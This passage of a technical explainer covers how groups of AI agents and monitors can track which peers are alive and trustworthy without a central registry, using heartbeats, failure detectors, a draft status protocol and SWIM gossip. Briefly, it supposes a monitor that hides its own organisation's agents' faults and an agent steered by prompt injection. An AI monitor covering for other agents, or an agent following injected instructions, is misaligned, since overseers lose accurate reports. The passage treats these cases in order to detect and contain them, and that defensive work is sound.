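# Tracking which cooperating AI agents and monitors are alive and trustworthy without a central registry

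## What agents need to know about each other, and why there may be no registry

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages with other programs. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent plans, others carry out parts of the plan and still others check the results. A monitor is an agent or simpler program that checks other agents and reports or stops bad behaviour. Every member of such a group depends on the rest, its peers, so it needs a record, called a membership list, of which peers there are and what state they are in.

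The obvious way to keep such records is a registry, a service everyone consults for the authoritative list of agents and their status. Most methods that avoid one come from distributed computing, where engineers have long had to track which machines in a large cluster still work. Tracking agents is harder because a language model can keep producing fluent, well-formed messages even when its work is worthless or an attacker is steering it.

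The running example is a group of 200 agents, 20 of which are monitors. Three organisations operate them, for example a manufacturer, a freight carrier and an insurer that handle shipments together, and none has authority over the others. Members check their peers in one-second periods, and the number of peers each member checks per period depends on the method.

### Four questions about a peer

Before one of the carrier's agents hands a customs form to one of the manufacturer's, it needs to know whether that peer belongs to the group, is running, does its work properly, and is honest. A peer can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so a single status such as "OK" is not enough.

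An agent can belong to a group without running. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets anyone enter an agent in a public list on a blockchain. It covered about 173,000 agents registered on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that declared at least one address for a service. Even these agents, roughly 12,000 or 7% of the total, may not be running, because declaring an address doesn't prove that a service is there. Agents can also run without belonging to any group, as when teams inside a company deploy "shadow" agents that they never register.

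An agent can be running and still do bad work. Language-model agents usually rent their model from an outside provider, which may limit their use. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* that exhausted quotas show up as poor answers, so the problem may not look like a fault. In the example, the manufacturer's agent might reply to every check within a second and still return customs forms with half the fields wrong.

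An agent that does good work may still be dishonest. Suppose one of the insurer's monitors reviews shipments accurately all week but leaves out every fault that the insurer's own agents commit. A peer that samples its reports on the other two organisations will find them excellent. An attacker could also plant instructions in a document that an agent reads (a prompt injection), and the agent, still in good standing and with a clean record, would keep talking to its peers as before.

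Knowing that an agent is honest does not settle the other three questions either. An honest member may go silent for 40 seconds while it restarts for an upgrade, and peers would be wrong to remove it permanently. An agent may also report its results truthfully and still be bad at the task. Each question therefore needs its own evidence: a credential or list entry for membership, recent messages for whether the agent is running, and samples of its output for quality. Honesty is the hardest to check because peers mostly have to compare what an agent tells one of them with what it tells another, or with what actually happened.

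### Crash, gray and Byzantine failure

Distributed computing has names for the ways in which a member can fail, and they line up roughly with the last three questions.

In a crash failure, an agent stops and sends nothing more. This is the mildest kind of failure, since a crashed agent does no further harm. However, its peers cannot observe the crash itself, only silence, which a slow agent or a broken network link also produces.

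In a gray failure, an agent keeps giving responses that are correct in form, but the quality of its work has fallen for a sustained period. One bad customs form is ordinary error, since every language model gets some answers wrong. Availability checks miss gray failures entirely. *MeshHeal* (2026), a system for repairing networks of language-model agents, borrows from earlier research on computer systems the idea that such hidden decline may have to be inferred from what peers observe. It also notes that the usual remedies, repeated sampling and peer review, can rescue the answer to one task but don't identify the agent that keeps failing, so that agent continues to take part.

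A Byzantine fault is arbitrary misbehaviour, including lying and telling different peers different things. For example, one of the insurer's monitors might tell the carrier that agent 57 has failed and tell the manufacturer that it is fine. The cause may be accidental, such as a software bug that garbles half of an agent's messages, or malicious, such as an attacker using a stolen key. Byzantine faults can also look like milder ones, since a hostile agent can stop responding to selected peers or deliberately do poor work. Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence of a Byzantine fault in an agent that runs on a language model than in an ordinary program, because the model's output varies from run to run, and an honest agent may give two peers different answers to the same question.

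### What a registry does well

A current example is AWS Agent Registry, from Amazon's cloud division. AWS (2026) announced a preview on 9 April 2026. At the general release on 31 August, AWS (2026) described it as a private, governed catalog of the agents, tools and other resources within one organisation.

A developer publishes a record that describes an agent and how to reach it. The record starts as a draft, which the developer submits for a curator to approve or reject. Only approved records appear in searches by people or other agents. If the publisher edits an approved record, it returns to draft and needs approval again. The service can also detect agents throughout an organisation if they run on AWS's AgentCore platform, and administrators can have those agents added to the registry as drafts without any action by the team that built them.

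This kind of registry has two benefits that are hard to match when peers track each other. First, two developers with the same access who ask which agents are approved get the same list. Second, a curator can remove an agent in one place. Once the curator marks the agent's record as deprecated, builders can no longer find it, according to AWS's *Key capabilities*. Removal matters more for agents than for ordinary software packages, because agents can install, call or even generate other agents. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for such a registry, concludes that machines must be able to enforce withdrawal.

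Of the four questions, though, AWS Agent Registry mainly answers the one about membership. Its record states (draft, pending approval, approved, rejected, deprecated) describe a review process, and none of them shows whether an agent is running. On quality and honesty, AWS staff write in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a repost of the launch post, that the information behind an approval is today "limited to what the publisher provides". They list security assessments, per-agent performance metrics and enforcement of the registry's decisions on actual calls as future work. Deprecation removes an agent from search results, but a client that looked it up earlier may still hold its address and a working password.

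None of this is inherent in registries. A central server can also track which agents are running, as the Agent Status Protocol, a draft from October 2026, proposes. Arguments for and against a registry should therefore consider a well-designed one that includes live status.

### What a registry costs

The usual complaint about a registry is that it is a single point of failure. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2025) makes this complaint about agent directories. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar one about central controllers, which are programs that direct every exchange between agents. It warns that the whole network may collapse if an attacker takes over a controller. Both papers argue this without measuring it. The warning about controllers also applies only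 partly to registries, since a registry that only lists agents has less power than a program that commands them.

The harm an outage does depends on which of two responses the designers chose beforehand, and neither is safe for every task. If agents refuse to deal with any peer whose status they cannot confirm, all 200 stop when the registry stops. If they carry on with the last copy of the registry they fetched, work continues, but nobody can remove an agent, so one that turned hostile a minute before the outage stays trusted until the service returns.

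An attack on the registry would be worse than an outage. A registry is useful because it gives the same answer to every agent that consults it, so anyone who gains write access can mislead them all by adding an impostor or removing all 20 monitors from the list.

The complaint that a registry is a bottleneck looks weaker, at least at this size. If each of the 200 agents in the example sends the registry one sign of life per second, the registry receives 200 short messages per second, which a single ordinary server can handle. If every agent also downloads the full list each second, the server sends 40,000 status entries per second, which is still manageable, and far fewer if it sends only changes. Without a registry, the naive approach is for each agent to check every other agent directly, which creates more traffic: 200 × 199 = 39,800 checks per second, plus the replies. Gossip, in which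 agents pass news to a few randomly chosen peers, exists largely to avoid that quadratic growth. Li and colleagues argue that the number of options before a central controller grows combinatorially with the number of agents, but that applies to deciding who should talk to whom, while a registry only has to keep a longer list.

The remaining drawback, ownership, seems the most serious in the example. Whoever runs the registry can delist a competitor's agent, delay an approval or watch who looks up whom. That control is normal within one company, but when a manufacturer, a carrier and an insurer share a registry, the two that don't run it may refuse to give the third that power.

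The industry's own plans reflect this. When Google announced an open specification called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), it wrote that there was no standard way to find and verify agents across organisations. The specification does not create a common registry. "The goal isn't a single global catalog of every resource," InfoQ (2026) quotes Jennifer Marsman, a Microsoft engineer, who expects many discovery services and adds that ARD replaces neither authentication nor an organisation's own decisions about trust. Each publisher decides what its catalog holds, who sees it and when to revoke access, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, another repost of an AWS article. In the example, the carrier could search the insurer's catalog but could not remove a misbehaving agent from it, and there would be no central registry from which to remove the agent either.

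A blockchain registry has no owner to screen applicants, so it fills with placeholders, as the ERC-8004 figures show. Xiong and colleagues found that, on Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents.

### When a replicated registry is the better choice

A registry can be replicated across several servers, each holding a copy of the same list. A change counts only when a majority of the servers has accepted it. A registry with three servers keeps working after one crashes, and a registry with five keeps working after two crash. When the network splits, only a side with a majority of the servers can make changes, so there cannot be two conflicting official lists.

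A company that runs 30 agents in one cloud account should use only a replicated registry. Every agent's operator already accepts the registry's owner, the agents generate very little traffic, and replication removes most of the risk of an outage. The agents do depend on the registry, but they avoid the conflicting membership lists that regularly cause trouble in decentralised designs. The same advice applies to much larger groups under one owner, as long as the network between the agents and the registry servers is dependable. It matters most where conflicting views of the group could do real damage, for example when exactly one agent may release a payment.

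Replication does not protect against a bad entry, which is copied along with the rest, or a stolen administrator password. It also does not settle who owns the registry. The three organisations could each host one copy, which is reasonable if they fear only crashes. Three copies are too few if they fear each other, because the standard protocols need four to tolerate one dishonest host.

### Designs that keep a central issuer

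Systems called "decentralised" often still have a centre, but with a smaller role. The common arrangement separates admission from daily tracking. An issuer checks an agent once and signs a credential, a statement that ties the agent's cryptographic key to its name and operator. Any peer can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, and the peers then track among themselves which agents are still running and which do good work.

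| Design | Who admits and removes agents | Who tracks which agents run | What stops when the centre fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single registry with live status | Its owner | The registry | Admission, removal and status |
| Replicated registry | Its owner | The registry | The same, but only if most copies fail |
| Central issuer, peers track | The issuer | The peers | Admission, renewal and removal |
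| No central part | The peers, by an agreed rule | The peers | There is no centre |

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a design that distributes lookup but keeps a single root of trust. This "Agent Root" publishes a catalog of trusted registries. Each registry binds an agent's public key and software version to its certificates and writes the evidence to a public log. Separate servers called resolvers copy the catalog from the root and answer searches, leaving out agents whose credentials have expired or whose registry is no longer in good standing. The paper reports a test of registration and discovery on an Alibaba Cloud agent platform.

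It is also possible to do without an issuer. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely used standard for messages between agents, an agent can publish a description of itself at a fixed address on its own web domain. This requires no registry, though it still relies on the domain name system. However, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that malicious agents can falsify their descriptions, for instance by advertising themselves as financial advisers to attract traffic. The paper's remedy is to verify who issued a credential, which again requires an issuer. Without an issuer, nothing prevents a single party from joining under many names.

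The natural arrangement for the 200 agents lies between the extremes. Each of the three organisations issues credentials to its own agents and can withdraw them. The other two accept those credentials for that organisation's agents only, and no server holds the status of all 200. Agent 57's peers therefore have to work out whether it is still running from the messages they receive or fail to receive.

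## Deciding that a silent agent has failed

Suppose one of the carrier's agents expects a message from agent 57 and none comes. Agent 57 may have crashed, its message may be delayed in the network, or it may be waiting for a slow model. If the carrier's agent knew that a working peer sends a message every second and that no message takes more than five seconds to arrive, it could wait six seconds and be certain that agent 57 had failed.

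If message delay has no known limit, the carrier's agent can't be sure that agent 57 has crashed, however long it waits. Whenever it stops waiting, agent 57 may have crashed, or it may be fine and its messages may be about to arrive. The carrier's agent has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows gives the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. Asking agent 57 directly doesn't help, because the reply can be late too.

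A distributed system is asynchronous if nothing limits message delays, clock drift or the time a member takes to complete a step. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the members of such a system reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed member from one that is only very slow.

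### What a failure detector can promise

Chandra and Toueg accepted that detection will sometimes be wrong and asked how much error a group can tolerate. In their model, every member has its own failure detector, a component that lists the peers it suspects have crashed. The detector may list a working peer by mistake and remove it later, and two members' lists may differ at the same moment.

Failure detectors can be described by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness is strong if every working member eventually suspects each crashed member permanently, and weak if at least one working member does. A detector that suspects everybody is complete but useless, so accuracy limits mistakes about working members. Strong accuracy means that nobody suspects a member before it crashes, and weak accuracy means that at least one working member is never suspected. Either form of accuracy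 can also be "eventual", meaning it holds only from some unknown moment on.

Weak completeness is easy to upgrade. Each member regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. A receiver adds those names to its own list but removes the sender, whose message shows that it was alive. This method assumes that members report honestly.

An eventually strong detector combines strong completeness with eventual weak accuracy. It may wrongly suspect 199 of the 200 agents forever, as long as the working agents at some point stop suspecting one particular working agent. Nobody needs to know which agent that is. Chandra and Toueg proved that such a detector is enough for the group to reach a common decision if a majority of its agents keep working.

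Say the 200 agents must choose which monitor takes over a shipment. Their procedure runs in rounds, each with a different coordinator:

1. Every member sends the coordinator its current preference and the number of the round in which it adopted it.
2. The coordinator waits for 101 preferences, picks the one with the latest round number and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each member adopts the proposal and confirms, or refuses if its detector suspects the coordinator.
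4. If the first 101 replies are all confirmations, the coordinator announces the decision. Otherwise the next round decides.

Any two sets of 101 members overlap, so every later coordinator hears from at least one member that adopted the winning proposal, and proposes it again. A false suspicion only wastes a round, and eventually the coordinator is a member that nobody suspects. The majority is necessary because, if the procedure had to survive 100 crashes, two halves of the group separated by slow messages could each take the other for dead and decide differently.

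In practice, this result means that a bad detector can delay the decision, perhaps indefinitely, but cannot make two members decide differently. The detector only has to be right for long enough to finish a round. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* call the procedure impractical because it sends so many messages, but say it has many of the features that the widely used protocols Paxos and Raft rely on.

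An older system called Isis forced out any member that it suspected, even if the member was working. This hid false suspicions from applications, but the group lost a working member each time, so Isis needed a cautious timeout of more than ten seconds. Agents that remove agent 57 whenever it is slow would likewise lose a worker. If they instead keep agent 57 in the group and give its customs form to another agent, both may file the form, so the customs system has to reject duplicates.

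### Heartbeats and fixed timeouts

Most detectors rely on heartbeats, short messages that a member sends at regular intervals. In the simplest version, a peer restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and suspects the sender if the timer runs out. Chandra and Toueg describe a variant that lengthens the timeout after each false suspicion. If delays have some limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. However, the timeout never shrinks, so after a period of long delays the detector stays slow to notice real failures.

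*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) identifies two flaws in the simple version, both caused by starting the timer when a heartbeat arrives. If a heartbeat travels unusually fast, the timer starts early, and the next heartbeat may miss the deadline even at normal speed. If the last heartbeat before a crash travels slowly, the timer starts late, and detecting the crash can take as long as the maximum message delay plus the timeout.

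Their remedy gives each heartbeat a deadline δ seconds after it was due to be sent. The sender sends one every η seconds. At each deadline, the peer trusts the sender only if it has received that heartbeat or a later one. It therefore detects any crash within δ + η seconds, however slow the network is. Chen and colleagues prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is more likely to be right about a working sender at a random moment. The version they present requires synchronised clocks.

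### Speed against false suspicion

Chen and colleagues measure a detector by three quantities:

- Detection time runs from a crash to the start of permanent suspicion.
- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a detector, because detectors with the same accuracy can make mistakes at different rates. A detector that alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 of false suspicion is right 75% of the time, and so is one that alternates between 3 seconds and 1. But the second makes four times as many mistakes, which is much worse if peers reassign work at each one.

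In the paper's example, a detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average and correct it within a minute. The example assumes that the network loses 1% of messages, independently of one another, and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The detector meets these requirements if the agent sends a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and each heartbeat's deadline is 20.03 seconds after it is sent. Three heartbeats can arrive before each deadline, so the detector wrongly suspects a live agent only if all three are lost or late.

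The table below shows how steep the trade-off is at that heartbeat rate when only the detection limit changes. The figures follow from their formulas, and the last column assumes that each of the 200 agents has one peer watching it.

| Crash detected within | Time between mistakes about one agent | Time between mistakes in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 4.7 hours | 85 seconds |
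| 30 seconds | 8 weeks | 6.7 hours |
| 40 seconds | 26 years | 47 days |

Waiting ten more seconds appears to improve accuracy enormously, but only because the model treats losses as independent. Real networks lose messages in runs. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent nearly 6 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, about ten per second. Only 0.4% went missing, but the five longest runs of losses lasted between 51 seconds and almost two minutes. Neither computer failed that week, so a detector with a 40-second limit would have made at least five mistakes, compared with the table's estimate of one in 26 years.

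### Suspicion on a scale

A fixed timeout also gives every application the same yes-or-no answer, although some reactions to silence are much less disruptive than others. Hayashibara and colleagues proposed a detector that outputs a number, φ (phi), which rises as the silence continues. Each application chooses its own thresholds. In their example, a program that distributes jobs stops sending new ones to a silent worker at a low threshold, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate one, and removes it from the list of workers at a high one.

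The definition is

φ = −log₁₀ P(a heartbeat arrives later than the silence so far)

If the estimated probability is right, a peer that acts at φ = 1 is mistaken about 10% of the time, at φ = 2 about 1% and at φ = 3 about 0.1%. The detector estimates this probability from the mean and standard deviation of recent gaps between heartbeats, assuming that the gaps follow a normal distribution. When the network slows down, the recorded gaps grow, so φ rises more slowly.

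Suppose agent 57's gaps have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and it has now been silent for 16 seconds, three standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a longer gap is 0.00135, so φ is about 2.9. But if 1 gap in 50 is actually that long, φ should be −log₁₀ 0.02 = 1.7. A peer that acts at 16 seconds would then raise a false suspicion about every eight minutes, instead of roughly every two hours as the normal distribution predicts.

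The φ of 2.9 depends on assuming that the gaps follow a bell curve. Chen and colleagues use a general inequality, which needs only the mean and standard deviation, to bound message delays when they don't know the distribution. Applied to these gaps, it guarantees only that at most 1 in 10 exceeds 16 seconds, which is φ = 1.

That assumption fits poorly even for the ordinary computers in the week-long test. The gaps there had a mean of 103.9 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 104.1, and a normal distribution with those values would make about a sixth of the gaps negative. Hayashibara and colleagues report that single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold reached 8 to 12. A threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million heartbeats, and the researchers sent far fewer heartbeats than that. It seems safer to treat φ as a score to tune on real data than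 as a probability.

On the same recorded heartbeats, the φ detector did about as well as one by Chen and colleagues, slightly better when tuned for speed and slightly worse when tuned for few mistakes. Its advantage is flexibility, and current software still includes versions of it. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* uses the same normal distribution, and Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* computes the mean and variance over a sliding window. Developers of Akka, the toolkit Pekko descends from, considered dropping the φ detector as their default. One of them argued in a 2013 ticket, Assembla's *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, that using it mostly meant tuning the acceptable pause between heartbeats, which is close to choosing a timeout by hand.

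### When the silent peer runs on a language model

For an ordinary server, gaps between heartbeats vary mainly because of the network and the load on the machine. An agent also pauses because of its work, and the lengths of these pauses don't cluster around an average. A model may take minutes to write a long answer, and a tool call may run a large search or generate an image. The model's provider may refuse requests for a while after the agent reaches its rate limit, and a request for human approval sent in the evening may wait until morning.

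An invented example shows the effect on the φ detector. Agent 57 sends a heartbeat whenever it finishes a step. Of every 100 steps, 95 take 10 seconds and 5 take 10 minutes because of a slow tool. The mean gap between heartbeats is then about 40 seconds and the standard deviation about 129 seconds, so φ reaches 3 after roughly 437 seconds. If agent 57 crashes during a 10-second step, its peers need more than seven minutes to notice. They also falsely suspect it during every slow tool call, nearly three minutes before the result arrives. Collecting more gaps won't help, because no bell curve fits two separate clusters. Peers would do better to compare each step with past steps of the same kind, but then the agent has to tell them which kind it is running.

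A small separate process can send a heartbeat every 10 seconds whatever the agent is doing, which makes the gaps between heartbeats regular again and lets the standard detectors work. These heartbeats prove only that the small process is running and can reach the network. They continue even if the agent's main loop, the part of the program that calls the model and the tools, hangs on a reply that will never come. The small process can also crash while the agent works normally.

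A heartbeat from the main loop is better evidence, but the programmer has to keep the loop running while it waits for a model's reply, or a 10-minute call will cause 10 minutes of silence. A heartbeat sent during the call proves that the loop is running, but not that the call will ever finish.

A progress signal fills that gap. The agent adds a counter to its heartbeats and raises it whenever it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. Peers might then suspect a crash after 25 seconds without a heartbeat, and a hang after 15 minutes in which heartbeats arrive but the counter doesn't change. The longer limit must exceed the longest legitimate step, so choosing a timeout is still a problem, but it no longer slows crash detection. The counter measures only activity, so an agent that keeps repeating the same failed call also keeps raising it. Finding such an agent requires checking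 its output.

### The Agent Status Protocol

Gosmar and colleagues turn these ideas into a common message format in their draft Agent Status Protocol. Agents send short status reports to a server, which passes them on to dashboards and other programs. The draft records an agent's state along five separate dimensions:

- Lifecycle covers whether the agent is, for example, starting up, idle, busy or shutting down.
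- Health covers conditions such as degraded performance, a rate limit or an exhausted budget.
- Task gives the state of each piece of work, for example working, waiting for approval or completed.
- Floor covers the agent's part in a conversation where agents take turns to speak.
- Governance covers restrictions, such as quarantine after a suspected prompt injection.

An agent can therefore be busy, rate-limited and waiting for approval at the same time, which a single "alive" flag could not express.

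Each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds, and the server marks its lifecycle state as "unreachable" if nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals. This fixed timeout tolerates one lost heartbeat. With a 10-second interval and 1% independent losses, the server would wrongly mark a given agent about once every 28 hours. In a group of 200, this would happen to some agent about every eight minutes. These mistakes would usually last only about five seconds, because the agent's next message restores its state. The draft lets the server raise the multiplier. Raising it to 3.5 would cut the mistakes to about one every 14 hours across the whole group, but detecting a crash would take 10 seconds longer.

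The server marks an agent's health as "stalled" if the agent keeps sending heartbeats and has a task in progress, but its progress counter has not risen within the time the agent declared. Tasks waiting for human approval, input or another agent do not count as stalled. The draft also recommends sending heartbeats from the main work loop.

This exemption is sensible but lets some failures go undetected. Agents normally report their own task states, so a faulty agent that claims to be waiting for approval will never count as stalled. Neither will two agents that have each delegated work to the other and wait forever. An optional maximum duration for each task would catch both cases if the agents declared one.

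The draft lets some outside reports override what an agent reports about itself. If the server marks an agent "unreachable", or the supervisor that runs the agent's process reports it "crashed", that status overrides the agent's own lifecycle report until the agent sends a new message. A guardrail, a program that screens agents' output, can quarantine an agent that reports itself as normal, and the agent cannot lift the quarantine. A human operator, or software acting for one, can overrule the guardrail. Reports from peers carry less weight. If several agents report that agent 57 doesn't answer their calls, the server shows those reports beside agent 57's report that it is healthy but does not change its health state.

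All this is still a version 0.1 proposal, and no standards body has endorsed it. The draft reports no tests, so it is unknown how often its rules would raise false alarms in a real group of agents.

### Which of these rules peers could apply themselves

The protocol relies on a status server, but the draft allows the server's functions to be distributed. For instance, agents can include status reports in their ordinary messages so that each participant builds its own view. The draft warns that this weakens detection and governance, because no component has an authoritative view, and it does not specify the details.

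| Rule in the draft | What a peer needs to apply it | What may go wrong without a server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unreachable" after 2.5 intervals | Heartbeats from the agent and its declared interval | Peers disagree, since each has its own connection to the agent |
| "Stalled" when progress stops | The progress counter, the declared time limit and the task states | A peer that misses a task update misjudges a legitimate wait |
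| Old reports never replace newer ones | A sequence number from each sender | Little, since every peer can compare numbers |
| A supervisor's "crashed" overrides the agent | A signed report and knowledge of who supervises the agent | The report reaches only some of the peers |
| A guardrail's quarantine overrides the agent | A signed order and an agreed list of who may quarantine whom | A peer that misses the order keeps working with the agent |

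The timing rules carry over well because a peer needs only a clock and the agent's own messages to apply them. The rules about authority are harder to carry over because they depend on prior agreement. In the example, the three organisations could agree that each one's operators may quarantine only its own agents. The insurer's guardrail could then warn everyone about a manufacturer's agent but could not require the carrier to act on the warning.

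The draft can give peers' reports little weight because it has a server and supervisors to fall back on. It leaves open whether several independent peers who agree should be able to change an agent's health state, and how many it would take. A group without a server has to decide this, because an agent that loses contact with a peer has mostly other peers' reports to go on. Having every agent send heartbeats to all 199 others would create the quadratic traffic that gossip is meant to avoid, so protocols such as SWIM have each member check one randomly chosen peer at a time and pass on the result.

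## Checking peers and spreading the result by gossip

When each of n agents sends heartbeats to the other n − 1, doubling the group roughly quadruples the traffic.

In *On Scalable and Efficient Distributed Failure Detectors* (2001), Gupta, Chandra and Goldszmidt calculated the minimum number of messages a group needs to detect failures. If the network loses every message an agent sends within the detection time, its peers can't tell it from a crashed agent and will report it as failed. If each message is lost independently with probability p, the probability of losing all m messages is pᵐ. To keep the probability of a false report no higher than P, an agent must therefore be able to send at least log P / log p messages within the detection time. With 5% loss and a limit of one in a million, each agent needs five messages, whether the group has 20 agents or 20,000.

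A central server that collects everyone's heartbeats reaches this minimum, but Gupta and colleagues reject it because the server must always be available and carries all the load. All-to-all heartbeats avoid the server but send each message to 199 peers, since every peer has to detect each failure itself. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, the waste comes from not separating failure detection from telling the group. SWIM separates them, so one member notices that agent 57 is silent and the rest learn of it through gossip.

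### How SWIM checks a peer

Das, Gupta and Motivala published SWIM in 2002. The name stands for "scalable weakly consistent infection-style process group membership", where "infection-style" means that news passes from member to member like a disease. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, review the protocol from the viewpoint of HashiCorp, a company whose open-source version, memberlist, runs in groups of more than 6,000 machines. Suppose agent 12 checks agent 57:

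1. Once per period, here one second, agent 12 picks one peer and sends it a ping. This time the peer is agent 57. If its reply arrives in time, the check is over.
2. If no reply arrives before a timeout, agent 12 picks k other members at random and asks each of them to ping agent 57.
3. A helper that receives a reply forwards it to agent 12. One forwarded reply is enough to clear agent 57.
4. If the period ends without a reply, agent 12 marks agent 57 as suspected and gossips the suspicion. Members that receive it mark agent 57 as suspected too, but keep it on their lists.
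5. If the suspicion reaches agent 57 and it is still running, it gossips a refutation.
6. If a member's suspicion timer runs out before a refutation arrives, that member declares agent 57 failed and gossips a confirmation. The others then treat agent 57 as failed.

Dadgar and colleagues consider SWIM's suspicion stage necessary in practice, and all three mature implementations they know of include it. Short summaries of SWIM often leave it out and end at step 3, with agent 12 declaring the failure at once. That matches the 2001 detector, for which suspicion was only an idea for future work.

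Helpers reach agent 57 by other routes. If agent 12 instead pinged agent 57 three more times itself, a bad connection between the two would make every attempt fail.

A successful check takes two messages, and each helper adds at most four. With three helpers per check (k = 3) and 5% message loss, a group of 200 working agents sends about 630 messages per second on average, and no more than 2,800 if every direct ping fails. The load on each agent stays the same as the group grows.

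### How soon somebody notices a crash

After agent 57 crashes, each of the other 199 agents picks it with probability 1/199 in any given period. The chance that nobody picks it is (1 − 1/199)¹⁹⁹, or about 1/e = 0.37. Somebody therefore checks it with probability 0.63, and the expected wait is

1 / (1 − 1/e) = e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58 periods

Group size hardly affects the wait, because each additional member also makes one check per period. If a fifth of the members have crashed, fewer are left to check the others, and the wait rises to 1.82 periods.

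If members choose peers purely at random, the wait for a check has no upper limit, although a crashed member would go ten periods without one only about once in 22,000 crashes. SWIM sets a limit by having each member shuffle its list of peers, work through it in order and then shuffle again. A peer may come first in one pass and last in the next, so for a list of m peers, at most 2m − 1 periods separate two checks by the same member. In the example, each list has 199 peers, so the limit is 397 seconds. Dadgar and colleagues note that the average wait stays the same because each member's list has its own random order.

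The limit also means that every working member itself eventually checks agent 57, even if all gossip about the crash gets lost. SWIM therefore has strong completeness as Chandra and Toueg defined it.

### How often a working agent fails the check

Let q be the probability that a message arrives. A direct check succeeds if both the ping and the reply arrive, which has probability q². A check through a helper takes four messages, so it succeeds with probability q⁴. If all members are working, one check wrongly fails with probability

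(1 − q²)(1 − q⁴)ᵏ

With 5% loss and k = 3, this is 0.0975 × 0.1855³ ≈ 0.0006. The 200 agents make 200 checks per period, so about one working agent fails a check every 8 periods. The table shows how strongly this rate depends on the number of helpers and the network.

| Helpers (k) | Time between false detections in the group, 5% loss | The same, 1% loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
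| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 8 seconds | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 31 days |

The formula multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if the network loses each message independently. Gupta and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the random choice of targets and the seconds between checks weaken any correlation between losses.

That defence works for trouble on agent 12's side or along the route, but not for trouble at agent 57, because every route ends there. If agent 57's connection drops for five seconds, every check during that time fails, however many helpers take part. The same happens if agent 57 answers pings from its main loop and the loop stops to wait for a language model. The right-hand column of the table is therefore far too optimistic for agents that pause.

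### Suspicion and refutation

A refutation has to override the suspicion, but messages can arrive late and out of order. If agent 57 merely announced that it was alive, a peer that received the announcement before the suspicion would end up wrongly suspecting it. SWIM solves this by including an incarnation number in every message about an agent, a counter that only that agent may raise.

Say agent 57 has incarnation number 4, so agent 12 gossips "57 suspected, incarnation 4". When this reaches agent 57, it raises its number and gossips "57 alive, incarnation 5". Peers that receive the second message ignore the first, whichever comes first. A programmer's guide, *swim for implementers* (2022), writes out the full order, in which each message overrides those to its left:

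alive 4 < suspected 4 < alive 5 < suspected 5 < … < failed

Only agent 57 can raise the number, so a peer that gets a reply from the agent cannot clear it of suspicion. Dadgar and colleagues point out that the SWIM paper describes such third-party refutations but that they don't work in practice.

Implementers disagree about whether the last item in the order, a declaration of failure, is final. In the programmer's guide, peers delete the agent and ignore everything it sends from then on. Dadgar and colleagues describe a version in which the agent can refute the declaration by raising its incarnation number. The second rule seems better for AI agents, which may go silent for minutes and then resume. However, it allows "flapping", in which a slow but healthy member is repeatedly declared failed and then healthy again, and its peers reassign its work each time.

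Suspicion makes detection much slower than 1.58 periods. In memberlist's standard configuration without later improvements, the suspicion timer is 5 × log₁₀ n periods, which is 11.5 seconds for 200 agents. The group would therefore declare a crashed agent failed after about 13 seconds. For a group of 128, the same calculation gives about 12.1 seconds, and Dadgar and colleagues measured a median of 12.4.

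The suspicion stage should remove most of the false detections in the table, but the formula doesn't account for that stage. According to *swim for implementers*, the SWIM paper never recalculates the number of helpers for a group that uses suspicion. Such a group might well need fewer helpers.

### Push, pull and push-pull

SWIM members attach news to the pings, requests and replies they already send, so it needs no separate messages. Each message has room for only a few items, so a member first sends the items it has passed on least often. It drops an item after λ log n transmissions, where the operator chooses λ.

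The effect of λ follows from a standard model of epidemics in which members meet at random. After λ ln n rounds, the expected number of members that still lack the news is about n^(2 − 2λ). For 200 agents and λ = 1.5, that gives 8 rounds and an expected 0.005 uninformed members, so roughly one item in 200 misses at least one member. With λ = 2, it takes 11 rounds, and about one item in 40,000 misses someone. Doubling the group to 400 adds only about one round.

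Gossip can spread by push, where members that have the news send it to a random peer, or by pull, where members ask a random peer for anything new.

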